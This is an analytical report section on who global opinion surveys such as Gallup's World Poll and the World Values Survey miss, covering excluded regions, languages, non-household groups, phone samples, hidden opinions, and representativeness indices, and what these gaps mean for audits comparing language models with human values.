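In 2025, Gallup excluded more than 5% of the population in at least 22 of the 140 countries and territories it surveyed, including 14 in sub-Saharan Africa. Gallup surveys far more countries in that region than the World Values Survey does, but it often misses the most violent parts of those countries.

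### Migrants in the Gulf states

In the Gulf monarchies, the largest group excluded used to be non-Arabs. Gallup's 2005 sample in Saudi Arabia included only Saudis and Arab expatriates aged 18 and over, which left out nearly half of the adult population. In Kuwait, the same restriction left out about one-fifth of adults in 2006.

By 2024, Gallup had replaced the ethnic restriction with one based on language. Non-Arabs in Saudi Arabia could take part if they could complete the interview in Arabic, English, Hindi or Urdu. Other Gulf states had similar rules with slightly different lists of languages.

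| Country | Interview languages in 2024 | Interview languages in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Arabic, English, Hindi, Urdu | The same |
| United Arab Emirates | Arabic, English, Hindi, Urdu | The same |
| Bahrain | Arabic, English, Hindi | The same |
| Oman | Arabic, English, Bengali, Malayalam | Arabic, English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu |
| Kuwait | No survey listed | Arabic, English, Bengali, Hindi |

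This is a large improvement, but its exact size is unknown because Gallup estimated the excluded share only under the old rule. Bangladeshis were the largest foreign nationality in Saudi Arabia's 2022 census, with about 2.1 million people, yet Gallup did not offer Bengali there. Some of them can manage in Hindi, Urdu or Arabic. In Oman, a worker who spoke only Malayalam could answer in 2024 but not in 2025.

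The rule change also breaks the time series. If the newly included migrants are half of all adults and their answers differ from those of other adults by ten percentage points, the Saudi average moves by five points even if nobody has changed their mind.

Some questions that matter particularly to migrants are also missing. Gallup's surveys in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates now include migrant workers, but in 2025 Gallup did not ask respondents there whether they had experienced discrimination because of their skin colour, religion, nationality or ethnic group, gender or disability.

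The World Values Survey has less consistent rules on migrants. In earlier waves, its target population was everyone who had lived in the country for at least six months, whatever their nationality. The rule for the eighth wave is narrower, according to WVS Indonesia. A sample must cover residents rather than just citizens if migrants make up more than half of the population, and migrant workers count after 24 months in the country. About 42% of Saudi Arabia's population was foreign in 2022, so a team there could apparently survey only citizens. A team in the Emirates, where migrants are a clear majority, would have to include them.

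### Which languages the surveys offer

World Values Survey teams translate the questionnaire into every language that is the first language of at least 15% of a country's population, according to Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They counted more than 50 languages in the seventh wave. Gallup has no such threshold and translates its questions into the "major conversational languages" of each country, more than 130 in total in 2025.

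National censuses show the practical effects of the two approaches. The last column of the table applies the 15% rule strictly, but World Values Survey teams may offer more languages than the rule requires. The South African team, for example, interviewed in seven languages in 2024.

| Country | Gallup's interview languages, 2025 | First languages in the census | Languages above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
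| Pakistan | Urdu | Punjabi 37%, Pashto 18%, Sindhi 14%, Saraiki 12%, Urdu 9% (2023) | Punjabi, Pashto |
| India | Hindi and ten others | Hindi 44%, all eleven together 89% (2011) | Hindi |
| South Africa | Afrikaans, English, Sotho, Xhosa, Zulu | Zulu 24%, Xhosa 16%, no other above 11% (2022) | Zulu, Xhosa |
| Guatemala | Spanish | Spanish 70%, Mayan languages 30%, none of them above 9% (2018) | Spanish |

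In Pakistan, Gallup interviewed only in Urdu, the first language of about one person in eleven. The 15% rule would require Punjabi and Pashto, but not Urdu. If a survey can afford just one language, Urdu is still the obvious choice, because it is the national language and many Pakistanis learn it at school or from television. But people with little schooling, especially in rural areas, are less likely to speak it well.

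The 15% rule works badly in countries with many languages. In India it would require only Hindi and leave out the first languages of more than half the population, including Bengali and Tamil, which each have tens of millions of speakers. Gallup's eleven languages there include the first languages of many more people. One is Assamese, although Gallup excluded the north-eastern states, where most Assamese speakers live.

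Gallup listed no excluded areas in Guatemala in 2025, but it conducted interviews only in Spanish. About three in ten Guatemalans grew up with a Mayan language. Many of them also speak Spanish, but those who do not would have been unable to take part even if their household was selected.

Gallup has stopped offering some languages. Its interviewers used Temne in Sierra Leone in 2006, but not in 2024 or 2025, although the Temne are one of the country's two largest ethnic groups. It also dropped Chinese in Malaysia, Russian in Israel, and Fulani and Songhay in Mali. Many Fulani and Songhay speakers live in the northern and central regions of Mali that Gallup now excludes, so the language and regional gaps partly overlap. In the United States, Gallup offered Spanish in 2023 but only English in 2024 and 2025.

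Missing languages can also leave out people who live outside the excluded areas. In Ethiopia's Somali region, the exclusions cover only the urban part, so interviewers could visit the villages. But the 2024 questionnaire existed only in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya, so villagers who spoke only Somali could not have answered it.

People who don't speak the interview language tend not to be visible in survey statistics. Interviewers in Pakistan can select a Pashto speaker who doesn't speak Urdu, so a failed interview would count as nonresponse rather than a coverage gap. Another visit can reduce most nonresponse, but another visit in Urdu would not help this person take part. Gallup's interviewers are not allowed to translate on the spot, because they have to read out the approved text. When they cannot interview a selected person, they move on to another household.

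### Whether the interview language changes the answers

People who speak a survey's language as a second language can take part, but they may answer differently than they would in the language they speak at home. Researchers can test this by asking comparable people the same questions in different languages.

*Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?* (Harzing, 2005) compared the answers of students in 24 countries who received a questionnaire in either English or their own language. The questions covered cultural values, reasons for choosing courses and the ideal job. Countries looked more alike when students answered in English. If Urdu has a similar effect in Pakistan, a survey in Urdu alone would make the country's language groups look more alike than they are.

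The largest effects come from moral dilemmas. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) asked people whether they would push a man off a footbridge to save five others, with each person randomly assigned to read the question in their native language or a foreign one. In the first experiment, with 317 people, 20% said they would push him in their native language and 33% in the foreign one. In the second, with 725 Spanish and English speakers, the shares were 18% and 44%. Language made almost no difference when saving the five required only pulling a switch. The researchers suggested that a foreign language dampens emotional reactions.

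A difference of 13 or 26 percentage points would be very large in an opinion survey, but most questions are unlikely to produce one. The footbridge dilemma is unusually emotional, and the participants had mostly learned their second language in a classroom, unlike someone who grew up speaking Pashto at home and Urdu in the street.

In *Language Shapes People's Time Perspective and Support for Future-Oriented Policies*, Pérez and Tavits (2017) randomly assigned people in Estonia who spoke both Estonian and Russian to an interview in one of the two languages. Russian grammar requires speakers to distinguish the future from the present, while Estonian grammar does not. People interviewed in Estonian gave more support to policies with long-term benefits, but not to a policy with no obvious connection to time. The experiment shows that the interview language can affect political answers even among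 fluent speakers. It is weaker evidence that grammar is the cause, since the two languages also have different political associations in Estonia.

These studies suggest that language effects are real but depend heavily on the question, so no single correction would work for a whole survey. Older survey data often lack the information needed to look for them. The combined World Values Survey file for 1981–2008 records the interview language for 140,222 respondents but not for the other 117,375, or 46% (World Values Survey, 2013). AI researchers have found that the language of a prompt also affects a model's answers, so a model's answers to an English prompt may differ from people's answers to a survey in Urdu for reasons unrelated to values.

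### The World Values Survey's rules and reports

Many of Gallup's samples would fall short of the 95% coverage that the World Values Survey requires in its eighth wave. That requirement seems to have an exception for remote areas where interviewers would not be safe. The published rules set no size limit for these areas, so it is unclear whether a sample that leaves out Amhara would pass.

National teams in the World Values Survey have to document much more than Gallup publishes. In the seventh wave, according to the survey, they completed a form describing the sampling frame, each stage of selection and the chance of selection at each stage. A scientific committee reviewed the sample design before fieldwork began or before the team hired a polling company.

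The published national reports are less uniform than Gallup's file. In Guatemala, the team included all 22 departments, according to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Guatemala*. In Russia, it included migrants and temporary residents but left out prisons, military settlements, hospitals and hotels, according to the association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Russia*. The Argentine team, by contrast, defined its target population as citizens. Such differences are easy to miss because each country has a separate document, whereas Gallup's entries can be compared in a single column.

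The reports have room to explain why places were left out, as the one on Myanmar shows. The World Values Survey's *Wave 7* report describes interviews with 1,200 adults in early 2020, in areas with 91% of the population. The team left out the states of Kachin, Kayah, Chin and Rakhine, explaining that some of these places were unsafe and others had so few people that skipping them saved time and money without much effect on coverage. Rakhine was originally in the sample, but near the end of fieldwork the team replaced it with Tanintharyi, in the south, because of fighting between the army and a local armed group.

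Replacements can also happen on a smaller scale. If interviewers in Myanmar could not enter a village because of violence or because the authorities stopped them, their supervisor could choose another one nearby. The final sample then has the right number of villages and balance of town and country, but it over-represents peaceful places. This bias would not show up in the 91% in the Myanmar report or the percentages in Gallup's file.

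The team based its sampling frame on the 2014 census, whose national total of 50,279,900 leaves out about 1.2 million people the census takers did not count, most of them Rohingya in Rakhine. The Rohingya were therefore missing from the population total as well as from the sample, and true coverage was slightly below 91%.

The Myanmar questionnaire was in Burmese only. This complied with the 15% rule because the Burmese-speaking majority makes up about two-thirds of the population and no minority accounts for much more than a tenth. But 13% of the interviews were planned for Shan State, where many people have another first language. The team also removed some questions it considered too sensitive.

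Gallup surveyed Myanmar by mobile phone in 2024 and 2025, during a civil war, and listed no excluded areas. This does not mean that its coverage was better, because a phone survey can miss people who have no phone or signal without formally excluding any district. In Ukraine, Gallup did list the occupied areas that Ukrainian mobile networks no longer reach as an exclusion. A blank entry in the file may therefore mean either full coverage or an unmeasured gap.

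The Myanmar survey also helps show how much a regional gap could affect an AI audit. Liu and colleagues compared language models with the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, using a score on which 1 is a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.788 for Myanmar, one of its lowest results. The score is based on the Wasserstein distance, so adding a missing 9% of the population can change it by at most 0.09, even if those people all held opinions at the opposite extreme. The four missing states therefore cannot account for all of the 0.109 difference between the two countries, although the Burmese-only interviews could also have contributed. An exclusion of 30%, as in Gallup's Ethiopian sample, could shift such a score by up to 0.30, far more than the difference between DeepSeek-R1's best and worst countries.

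## Population estimates and field experiments: people missed or unwilling to answer

A household survey can miss people even where interviewers face no danger and speak everyone's language. Some people do not live in a household, and others live in one that interviewers overlook or cannot reach. Some agree to an interview but do not say what they think.

### People outside households

Gallup leaves out homeless people, nomads, residents of institutions and members of the armed forces. In *Missing Millions and Measuring Progress towards the Millennium Development Goals* (2012), Roy Carr-Hill tried to count the people missing from the surveys that governments and aid agencies use to measure poverty.

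| Group | Estimate (millions) | How Carr-Hill reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Slum residents | 82.8–175.6 | 10–20% of people in urban slums |
| Refugees, displaced and stateless people | 36.5–73.0 | The UN refugee agency's count, doubled at the upper end to allow for unregistered refugees |
| Nomads and pastoralists | 21.8–43.5 | 10–20% of 217.5 million |
| Hospital patients | 20.0 | One per hospital bed |
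| Prisoners | 10.0 | World prison population |
| Total | 171.1–322.1 | |

The total includes nobody from the armed forces, unstable households or insecure areas. To allow for some of these people, Carr-Hill settled on 300 to 350 million, about 5% of the world's population at the time. Because he was counting the poor, he compared this figure with the poorest fifth of the world and concluded that almost a quarter of them were missing.

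The weakest step is the assumption that surveys miss 10–20% of slum residents and nomads, which accounts for about two-thirds of the total. Carr-Hill based this on informal conversations with census officials and the difficulty of identifying slum housing in satellite images. The upper figure for slums also looks like an arithmetic error, since it should be twice the 10% figure, or 165.6 million. The estimate also counts hospital patients, though most soon go home to a household that interviewers could select.

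Carr-Hill's later estimates are lower but inconsistent. *Missing Millions and Measuring Development Progress* (Carr-Hill, 2013) puts the number at 250 million in its abstract but at 300 to 350 million in its highlights. Both figures cover the same six groups: homeless people, residents of institutions, nomads, and people in unstable households, slums or insecure areas. *Non-Household Populations* (Carr-Hill, 2015) again gives at least 250 million, including about half a million in the United Kingdom. That is close to the midpoint of the 2012 range, so the papers may rest on much the same calculations. The figures are best read as a rough indication that hundreds of millions of people are missing.

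Carr-Hill's totals apply only partly to opinion polls. Pollsters leave out the same kinds of people, but his totals include children, whom most polls would not interview anyway. He also concentrated on the poor, so he left out better-off people in student dormitories, barracks and care homes. His insecure areas overlap with the regions that Gallup excludes, so adding his total to the population of those regions would count some people twice. The number of forcibly displaced people has also grown to well over 100 million, although many live in ordinary housing where an interviewer could find them.

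If the missing people's answers differed from everyone else's by 20 percentage points, a global result would be off by about one point. The error would be 2.3 points in the five Central Asian republics, where Carr-Hill put the missing share at about 11.5%, and under 0.2 points in the United Kingdom.

### People below the minimum age

Children are by far the largest group that opinion surveys leave out. About 2.4 billion people, or 29% of the world's population, are under 18, according to United Nations estimates. Survey organisers exclude them openly, stating that they are describing adults. Gallup's minimum age is 15, so it covers roughly 400 million people aged 15 to 17 whom most other surveys leave out. That is more than Carr-Hill's highest estimate for all his groups together.

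About half of Nigerians are under 18, compared with one in seven Japanese. If researchers weight countries by total population, each Nigerian adult's answers also represent about one child. Whether children should be counted is an ethical question, but a survey of adults provides no evidence about what children would say.

### Old censuses and new neighbourhoods

A slum that has grown up since the last census may be missing from the sampling frame. *Addressing Unintentional Exclusion of Vulnerable and Mobile Households in Traditional Surveys* (Thomson, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of Demographic and Health Surveys carried out since 2000. The frames were seven years old on average, and the oldest was 30. In 94% of the surveys, the frame came from the previous census.

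As in Lebanon, survey teams usually select areas in proportion to their recorded population and interview the same number of households in each. If a district has grown from 500 households at the census to 2,000 today, each household there is a quarter as likely to be selected as one in a district whose size has not changed. A team that lists the households again before interviewing can correct for this by giving the district's answers four times the weight. But weighting cannot help a settlement built on land that was empty at the census. Gallup's face-to-face interviewers follow a set route from a starting point instead of listing every household, so they may not notice how much a district has grown.

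Even a new census can leave out refugees, displaced people and residents of informal settlements, as Myanmar's left out the Rohingya. A newer sampling frame solves only part of the problem, as Thomson and colleagues found in a field experiment in Kathmandu in 2017 and 2018. They replaced the 2011 census with recent population estimates derived partly from satellite images, then randomly divided 60 areas between two methods. In half the areas, fieldworkers used the standard method of listing about 200 households and returning weeks later to interview a sample of them. In the other half, interviewers listed and approached every household in a much smaller area on the same day.

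Fieldworkers recorded 1.0 households per dwelling with the standard method and 1.9 with the same-day method. The second figure is imprecise, but it suggests that the standard method missed families and lodgers who shared a home. Fieldworkers using the same-day method also found more single adults, though those using the standard method found more people living in tents and shacks.

How a survey defines a household also affects whom it misses. The research team used a broader definition than the Demographic and Health Surveys do. The usual definition would have excluded 10% of the households in the same-day half of the Kathmandu sample, 17% in Dhaka and 11% in Hanoi. It would also have excluded 46.9% of single adults, the highest share of any group. The team chose parts of Dhaka and Hanoi where it expected many poor or mobile residents, so the percentages for those cities do not describe either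 city as a whole.

### Who answers the door

Once an interviewer has reached a selected household, the remaining losses are mostly nonresponse. Some interviewers, especially those who have felt unsafe at work, report avoiding difficult respondents. The completed interviews would not show this, because an easier household has replaced the difficult one.

Interviewers may also have some freedom to choose a person within the household. Afrobarometer's interviewers alternate between men and women, while the AmericasBarometer's fill quotas by age and gender. This freedom may favour people who happen to be at home and willing to talk.

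In 2018, Lupu, Montalvo and colleagues compared two ways of choosing whom to interview in a household, in and around San José, Costa Rica (*Comparing two common approaches to within-household sampling*, 2026). They planned 900 interviews and randomly assigned small census areas to one of the two methods. In some areas, interviewers asked for the adult with the most recent birthday and returned up to ten times to reach that person. In the others, they had to interview one man and one woman from each of three age groups, and moved on to another household if nobody suitable was available.

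The age-and-gender method was quicker and cheaper, and it produced a comparable sample. Lupu and colleagues also found no substantive differences in personality traits or political opinions. Where they could choose the fieldwork rules, they chose ones that made a difference more likely to appear, which strengthens the result. But the study covered only one metropolitan area, which had detailed census maps, and neither method included people who refused to take part.

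In some countries, interviewers and respondents need to be the same gender. *Gender Prespecified Sampling for Cost Control* describes a national survey in Qatar that fixed the respondent's gender before the interviewer selected anyone. Field costs were 27% lower than in an earlier survey, and respondents' characteristics, such as the gender ratio and the share of young people, did not differ significantly. This is weaker evidence than the Costa Rican experiment, because other things could have changed between the two surveys. Samples with similar age and gender ratios could also still differ in their opinions.

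### Who answers the phone

When the COVID-19 pandemic made home visits unsafe in 2020, Gallup switched its World Poll to the telephone and surveyed 116 countries and areas, calling only mobile phones in about half of them. Gallup (2021) reported that people were more likely to cooperate if they were young, male, single, employed, well educated and living in a city, even in countries where most people could be reached by phone.

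Gallup tried treating a mobile phone as a shared household device and selecting an adult at random from the household. The results varied, and large imbalances remained even where interviewers often spoke to someone other than the person who answered. In its methodology document, Gallup describes all the 2020 and 2021 samples as nationally representative, although the sampling frame contained only people with access to a phone. It returned to face-to-face interviews in most of the affected countries in 2022.

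*Can Remote Survey Methods Yield Nationally Representative Samples in LMICs?* (Collins, Contreras and colleagues, 2024) measured such imbalances by comparing 31 samples from nine low- and middle-income countries against large official household surveys. The table gives the average difference from the official figure in percentage points, before and after weighting. "Call list" means phone numbers collected during an earlier face-to-face survey, and the face-to-face samples come from Afrobarometer.

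| Group | Official share | Random phone numbers | Call list | Social media | Face to face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53% | −5, then +3 | 0, then 0 | −16, then −6 | −3, then −4 |
| Aged 55 and over | 20% | −12, then −7 | 0, then −3 | −10, then −7 | −4, then −4 |
| Did not complete primary school | 27% | −20, then −7 | +2, then −1 | −25, then −25 | −10, then −10 |
| Post-secondary diploma or degree | 17% | +12, then 0 | +6, then +6 | +50, then +47 | −3, then −3 |
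| Living in a major city | 36% | +9, then −3 | −5, then 0 | +29, then +31 | −2, then −2 |
| Employed before the pandemic | 65% | +8, then +7 | +2, then +1 | No data | −2, then −3 |

Weighting largely corrected the education imbalance in the random phone samples, but it did almost nothing for the social media samples, even the Colombian one, which had 968,431 responses. So few people with little schooling took part in these that researchers had hardly any of their answers to count more heavily. Weighting also failed to correct the share of people with jobs, which suggests that a sample can match the population on age or gender and still differ from it in other ways.

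Face-to-face interviews were better, but even after weighting, Afrobarometer's samples had ten percentage points too few people who had not completed primary school. The official surveys are also household surveys, so Collins and colleagues could not detect the absence of people living outside households. The official surveys were two to five years older than the samples, which adds some uncertainty.

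When a phone survey takes its call list from an earlier face-to-face survey, researchers can count how many people are lost at each stage. *Representativeness of individual-level data in COVID-19 phone surveys* (Brubaker, Kilic and Wollburg, 2021) compared phone respondents in Ethiopia, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda with everyone in the earlier face-to-face surveys. In Ethiopia, 5,374 of 6,770 households had given a phone number, and 3,249 of these completed a phone interview. About 21% of the original households therefore could not take part by phone, and another 31% had given a number but did not complete an interview.

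Participants were older and better educated than other adults, and more likely to be the head of a household or the head's spouse. They differed from Gallup's young respondents probably because interviewers in Nigeria and Uganda tried the household head first, whereas random dialling reaches whoever has the phone. Brubaker and colleagues reweighted the answers using detailed information from the earlier surveys. This moved the results closer to the general adult population, but most differences remained statistically significant and the estimates became less precise.

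### People who answer but hold back

People can take part in a survey and still hide their opinions, especially about a government that punishes dissent. Researchers try to measure this with a list experiment, in which people say how many items on a list they agree with but not which ones.

In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) explain the method with an experiment from January 2015. They randomly divided a national sample of about 1,600 Russians into two groups. One group saw the names of three politicians and said how many they supported. The other group did the same with Vladimir Putin added to the list. Because the groups were random, they should support the first three politicians equally, and any difference in the average number should come from support for Putin.

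People in the first group supported an average of 1.11 politicians, and people in the second, whose list also included Putin, supported an average of 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81% of people supported Putin. When interviewers asked directly, 86% said they did. The five-point difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment gave little sign that people were lying.

The method is much less precise than a direct question. Its margin of error was about ten percentage points, compared with less than two for the direct answers. It can also fail to protect people's privacy, because someone who supports everyone on the list, or nobody, reveals their view of Putin.

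The gap widened in 2020 and 2021, when 63% to 69% of Russians told interviewers that they supported Putin but the list estimates were 9 to 23 points lower. People could have become more afraid, since the authorities had jailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in early 2021. But some respondents count fewer items as a list gets longer, which is called artificial deflation and could also lower the estimates. To check for this, Frye and colleagues ran the same experiment with people whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie about, such as the late Cuban leader Fidel Castro. They repeated the test in June 2022, four months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and also used lists of statements instead of politicians.

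| Support in June 2022 | Direct question | List of politicians | List of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | 84% | 63% | 55% |
| Castro | 54% | 40% | 23% |

The list of politicians lowered estimated support by 21 points for Putin and 14 for Castro, so only seven points of Putin's drop might be due to fear. With the list of statements, estimated support fell slightly more for Castro than for Putin. Neither difference between the two men is large enough to rule out chance.

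The argument assumes that Russians were honest about Castro. This seems reasonable, particularly as the 2021 experiments also produced a lower estimate of support for the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, 39% compared with 61% from direct questions. If fear explained all of these results, Russians would have to be about as nervous about discussing Brezhnev as Putin. The evidence on Navalny is harder to interpret. His support was about the same with both methods, but artificial deflation could have concealed some supporters who were unwilling to say so when asked directly. Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they do not rule out some overstatement.

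Chinese respondents also seem to overstate their support for the authorities, but researchers disagree about how much. In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang found that respondents overstated their trust in both central and local government, although a majority still trusted the central government. Respondents also overstated their support for abolishing the presidential term limit, and the two researchers found no evidence that a majority really favoured it. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* reports bias in all four list experiments in a web survey about support for the regime.

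Estimates of the overstatement in China range from none, in list experiments in the World Values Survey, to more than 25 percentage points, in online surveys from 2020. The World Values Survey lists included facts that others could check, such as whether a person attended a weekly sports match, so respondents may not have felt anonymous. The online surveys used lists of statements, the format that lowered measured support for Castro by 31 points in Russia. Artificial deflation could therefore explain much of the larger figure.

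Artificial deflation cannot easily explain another result from the same online surveys. The share of people who said fear kept them from protesting was 8% with a direct question and nearly 40% with a list. Deflation would have lowered the list figure. Some people in China are therefore probably hiding their views, though the exact number is uncertain.

AI researchers compare models with people's direct answers, so a model that matched private opinion would score worse in a value audit than one that repeated those answers. Other people don't answer sensitive questions, and in China this appears to be more common among women and people outside the Communist Party. If researchers drop the missing answers, they lose a larger share of these groups' views than of others'.

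### How surveys record sex and gender

Some people take part in a survey but can't be identified in the data because of how interviewers record them. Wysmułek (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Sex in Surveys*, examined how 23 cross-national survey projects recorded sex and gender between 1966 and 2017. Her introduction refers to 3,715 national surveys in 142 countries, but the analysis covers 3,329 surveys in 156 countries, with about 4.4 million respondents.

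Only one of the 3,329 surveys, the AmericasBarometer's 2017 survey in Canada, offered an answer other than male or female. Where the documents show how the answer was obtained, interviewers usually wrote down what they saw without asking. Other surveys asked the respondent or used a population register, and the method could differ between countries in the same survey round. For 51 of the 174 rounds, the documents contain no explanation of the method.

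Estimates of the share of people who are intersex, transgender or nonbinary run from about 0.5% to 2%. At 0.5%, that would be about 22,000 of the 4.4 million respondents. But fewer than 2,900 respondents have a missing answer. Wysmułek considered whether these might be people who did not fit the two categories, though some are probably errors.

These people may well have been interviewed, so this is not a coverage gap, but nobody can separate their opinions from everyone else's. Even with a better question, a sample of 1,200 would include only 6 to 24 people from these groups, too few for a reliable comparison with a model. Researchers would need to combine several surveys or interview additional people. The existing categories also affect audits that compare models with men and women, such as Czolgowski and Iyasele's, because those groups may partly reflect interviewers' assumptions.

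### Whether missing people think differently

As with absent countries, a count of missing people does not show whether they hold different values. Carr-Hill counted missing people, and Thomson and colleagues compared their households and living conditions, but neither set out to compare their opinions with everyone else's. Homeless people might well differ from the rest of the population on trust in the police but not on the importance of family, and only interviews with them could show whether they do.

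A group's size still limits how much including it can change a global result. Including the world's prisoners could change the result by little more than 0.1 percentage points, while including children could change it by up to 29 points.

Researchers know more about underrepresented groups than absent ones, because they can compare the members they reached with other respondents. Suppose people who did not complete primary school differ from everyone else by 20 points on some question. The random phone samples, which had 20 percentage points too few of them, would be off by four points before weighting, and Afrobarometer's samples by two. This holds only if the people reached resemble those who were missed, which is doubtful for phone surveys. Someone with little schooling who owns a phone and agrees to a long interview may not think like a neighbour who has no phone.

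## Statistical scores of how far samples depart from the world's population

When a survey misses countries, districts or people who do not answer the phone, its sample differs from the population. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a single score for the size of this mismatch. *About* (Hadfield and Konya, 2025) credits the index to Hadfield and Konya. Konya works at the company Remesh.ai, and Hadfield works at the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs one of the surveys the index compares, an online survey about AI called Global Dialogues.

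### How the index works

The calculation divides the population into groups that do not overlap, such as Indian women aged 25 to 34. If *p*ᵢ is a group's share of the sample and *q*ᵢ is its share of the population, the index over all *K* groups is

$$\mathrm{GRI} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K} |p_i - q_i|$$

A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. The sum is halved to avoid counting each mismatch twice, since one person too many in one group means one too few in another.

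Suppose three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of a population but 80%, 20% and 0% of a sample. The differences are 20, 10 and 10 percentage points. Half of their sum is 20 points, so the index is 0.80. Adding the smaller of each group's two shares (60%, 20% and 0%) gives the same result. The index therefore cannot exceed the share of the population in groups that the survey reached, which is 90% here.

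Hadfield calls scores of 0.8 to 1.0 "excellent" and scores of 0.6 to 0.8 "good". The example's score of 0.80 is on the border, although a tenth of the population is absent from the sample. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Python Library*, a guide to the software that calculates the index, starts "excellent" at 0.90 and would rate the same sample "good". A sample with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% leaves nobody out but would also score 0.80.

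A second measure, the diversity score, is meant to detect groups with no respondents. It is the share of sizeable groups with at least one respondent, or two out of three in the example. In the paper, a group is sizeable if its population share is above 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of interviews. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Methodology* sets the threshold at half that level. With 1,000 interviews, the paper's threshold is a thousandth of the world's population, or about eight million people. A country the size of Togo could be missing altogether without lowering the diversity score, because each of its gender and age groups would fall below that threshold.

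The population figures come from the United Nations and the Pew Research Center. The table shows the three most detailed groupings and the highest index that a sample of a given size can reach.

| Grouping | Population figures | Groups | Best score, 100 interviews | Best score, 1,000 interviews | Best score, 2,000 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, gender and age | United Nations, 2023 | 2,699 | 0.430 | 0.792 | 0.873 |
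| Country and religion | Pew, 2010 | 1,607 | 0.721 | 0.938 | 0.965 |
| Country and urban or rural residence | United Nations, 2018 | 449 | 0.714 | 0.950 | 0.976 |

No small sample can score 1, because 1,000 people cannot fill 2,699 groups. Hadfield estimated the ceiling for each sample size by simulating 1,000 almost ideal samples of that size. A survey's "efficiency" is its actual score divided by the ceiling for its size, which is a fairer way to judge a small survey.

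The full scorecard has 13 groupings, based on country, region, continent, gender, age, religion and urban or rural residence. None of them uses education, language or region within a country. Gallup's Ethiopian sample could leave out all of Amhara without losing any points, as long as the remaining respondents had the right mix of ages and genders. A phone survey with far too few people who had not completed primary school could also score well. Hadfield points out that even a high score doesn't guarantee accurate results, because participants may not be typical of their group.

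### What weighting can repair

If a sample has the wrong proportions, an analyst can weight the answers. In the example, each answer from the first group would count 0.75 times (60 divided by 80) and each answer from the second 1.5 times (30 divided by 20). The third group has no answers to weight, so the analyst can only weight the first two groups to two-thirds and one-third of the total and let them stand in for the third.

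If 40% of the first group, 60% of the second and 90% of the third agree with a statement, the true figure for the population is 51%. The raw sample gives 44%, and weighting raises this to 46.7%. The remaining error of 4.3 points comes entirely from having no one from the third group in the sample.

Weighting also makes an estimate less precise, because the result leans on the answers of fewer people. The design effect measures this loss. Hadfield uses a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish:

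$$d = \sum_{i} \frac{q_i^2}{p_i}$$

The sum covers only groups with at least one respondent, and their population shares are rescaled to add up to one. In the example, the shares become 2/3 and 1/3, and the design effect is 0.444/0.8 + 0.111/0.2, or 1.11. The effective sample size is the number of interviews divided by the design effect, so a sample of 1,000 is as precise as 900 interviews allocated in proportion to these shares.

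With 900 interviews, the margin of error is about 3.3 points, so the range around the 46.7% estimate ends just below the true 51%. Ten times as many interviews would cut the margin to about one point, but the range would still be centered on the same wrong estimate.

If the survey had found ten members of the third group among its 1,000 respondents, making the sample shares 79%, 20% and 1%, weighting could correct the result and centre the estimate on 51%. But each of the ten would count ten times, which would raise the design effect to 1.91. The effective sample size would fall from 900 to about 525, so the survey looks better on that measure alone if it leaves the group out.

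The index and the design effect also differ in how they respond when a sample has too many or too few people from a group. If a group has 10% of the population but 1% of the sample, and everyone else is in a second group, the index is 0.91 and the design effect is 1.82. If the first group instead has 1% of the population and 10% of the sample, the index is still 0.91 but the design effect is only 1.09. Sampling too few people from a group makes the result depend on a handful of answers, whereas the extra interviews in an oversampled group are merely wasted.

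Kish's formula covers only the effect of weighting. *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, by Kalton, Brick and Lê, includes other sources of variance, such as clustering. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so ten interviews in one village provide less information than ten in different villages. In Lebanon, interviewers visited ten households per cluster. If the correlation between neighbours' answers were 0.05, clustering alone would produce a design effect of 1.45 and reduce 1,200 interviews to the equivalent of about 830. Online surveys such as Global Dialogues do not cluster their respondents this way, so Hadfield's effective sample sizes overstate the precision of face-to-face surveys relative to online ones.

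The formula can also overstate a loss. According to *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, Kish derived it for weights that vary for reasons other than statistical efficiency. If opinions vary much more in one group than in others, interviewing extra people there can be efficient, even though their answers then need smaller weights.

### Scores for five surveys

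The next table combines data from Hadfield and the Collective Intelligence Project. The figures for the World Values Survey and Global Dialogues are averages over seven waves.

| Survey | Compared with | Interviews | Index by country, gender and age | Index by country alone | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | The world | 57,600 per wave | 0.20 | 0.31 | 5,695 |
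| Global Dialogues | The world | 1,075 per wave | 0.34 | 0.60 | 189 |
| Pew, 2024 | Its 35 countries | 41,483 | 0.48 | 0.56 | Not given |
| Afrobarometer, 2021–2023 | Its 39 countries | 53,444 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 16,152 |
| Latinobarómetro, 2023 | Its 17 countries | 19,200 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 5,666 |

The last three surveys look best partly because their scores cover only the countries they surveyed, so missing countries don't lower them. Afrobarometer's 39 countries have roughly 14% of the world's population, so if the survey were compared with the whole world, it could not score above about 0.14 by country, gender and age.

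The World Values Survey and Global Dialogues can be compared directly, and Global Dialogues scores higher with about one-fiftieth of the interviews. It scores 0.34, which is 43% of the best possible score for a sample of 1,000. Hadfield attributes the higher score to the number of countries, about 59 per wave compared with 40 for the World Values Survey. That can't be the whole explanation, because the World Values Survey's recent waves each covered about 60 countries, and its large waves still scored only 0.17 to 0.22.

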